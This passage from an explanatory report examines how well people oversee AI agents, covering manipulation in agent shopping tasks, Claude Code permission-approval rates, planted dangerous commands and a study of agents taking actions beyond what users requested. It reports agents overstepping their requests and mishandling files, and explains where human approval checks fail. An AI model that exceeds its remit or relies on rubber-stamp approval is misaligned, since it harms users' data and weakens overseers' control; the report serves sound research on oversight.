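Supervisors avoided the manipulation in these five tasks 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for people working alone. Supervision seems to have helped here too, but supervisors still often failed to avoid the manipulation. The researchers attribute part of the gain to caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, so they avoided some manipulations without recognising them. This habit is safe, but the measure gives it too much credit, because someone who stopped the agent every time would avoid every manipulation without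 completing any task.

Supervision also had drawbacks. People said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66 percent of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59 percent of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice.

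Following the agent took up attention that people could otherwise have given to the page, which bears on the premise that checking takes effort. The premise about noticing errors is also relevant, because the agent's choices determined which parts of the page people looked at. A chatbot's recommendation can narrow someone's attention too, but a person who does the shopping still sees the other products.

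### What approval rates can and can't show

In the experiments, each person made at most a few dozen decisions, whereas someone who works with a coding agent may approve hundreds of actions a day. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of the agent's permission requests, and suggested that many users click without reading.

An approval rate alone can't establish overreliance, because overreliance depends on which requests people approve. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A careful user who rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97 percent and no overreliance. A careless user who rejects 30 at random has the same approval rate but approves about 29 of the harmful requests. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent, and a 97 percent rate would mean users were rejecting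 many harmless requests.

Anthropic notes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. It also found that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that the same users don't approve everything. But people may reject a plan because they want something different, and a plan gives them more to disagree with than a request to list the files in a folder. The difference between 3 and 39 percent therefore doesn't measure a difference in how carefully users review.

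Quick approval can also be sensible. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and careful reading would always reveal it. Reading each request is then worth only 0.6 seconds if the harm takes ten minutes to repair, but almost two and a half minutes if it would destroy 40 hours of work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners said that how closely they watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt and how much they trusted the agent. They may misjudge the risk, but we can't tell whether they do from an approval rate.

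Other people approve harmful actions because they can't tell from the request what will happen. Zhong and colleagues found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request was uninformative, and some reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a setup script names the script but doesn't describe what it will do to the user's files. Someone who approves it may lack the information to refuse rather than trust the agent too much. These reports describe cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often users approve harmful requests.

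Approval rates also leave out the many actions that agents take without a permission request, and the times when users interrupt an agent. According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Users in those sessions may still be watching. According to Digital Watch, some users let the agent work for more than 40 minutes at a time, and experienced users interrupt it when something looks unusual.

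Planting harmful requests avoids the main problem because researchers then know which requests a person should reject. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. They rejected it only 13.6 percent of the time. An automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The comparison does not include how many safe commands the check would block.

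The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less reason to fear a destructive command than users working on their own projects. The decline in rejections over a session is consistent with the premise that success makes people less vigilant, but tiredness would produce the same decline. So would a difference between testers, if those who got through many requests tended to click fastest.

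People rejected far more unwanted actions in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing for each whether the system should allow it, ask them first or never allow it.

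The paper's counts imply that people who set their own rules blocked about 40 percent of excessive actions, while people who reviewed every action blocked about 60 percent. The rules could block little on their own because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules.

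The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once setup was counted. People also did not reject more of the excessive actions. This suggests that fewer interruptions alone do not make people careful, although 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. The groups also differed in more than the number of requests, because people who had written their own rules may have felt protected by them.

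The rejection rate was higher in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's, but the difference is hard to interpret. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment went beyond the request, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants had also judged examples of each kind of action beforehand, which may have made them more alert. And a participant who approved an action that went beyond the request may have missed the problem, or may have noticed the extra help and welcomed it.
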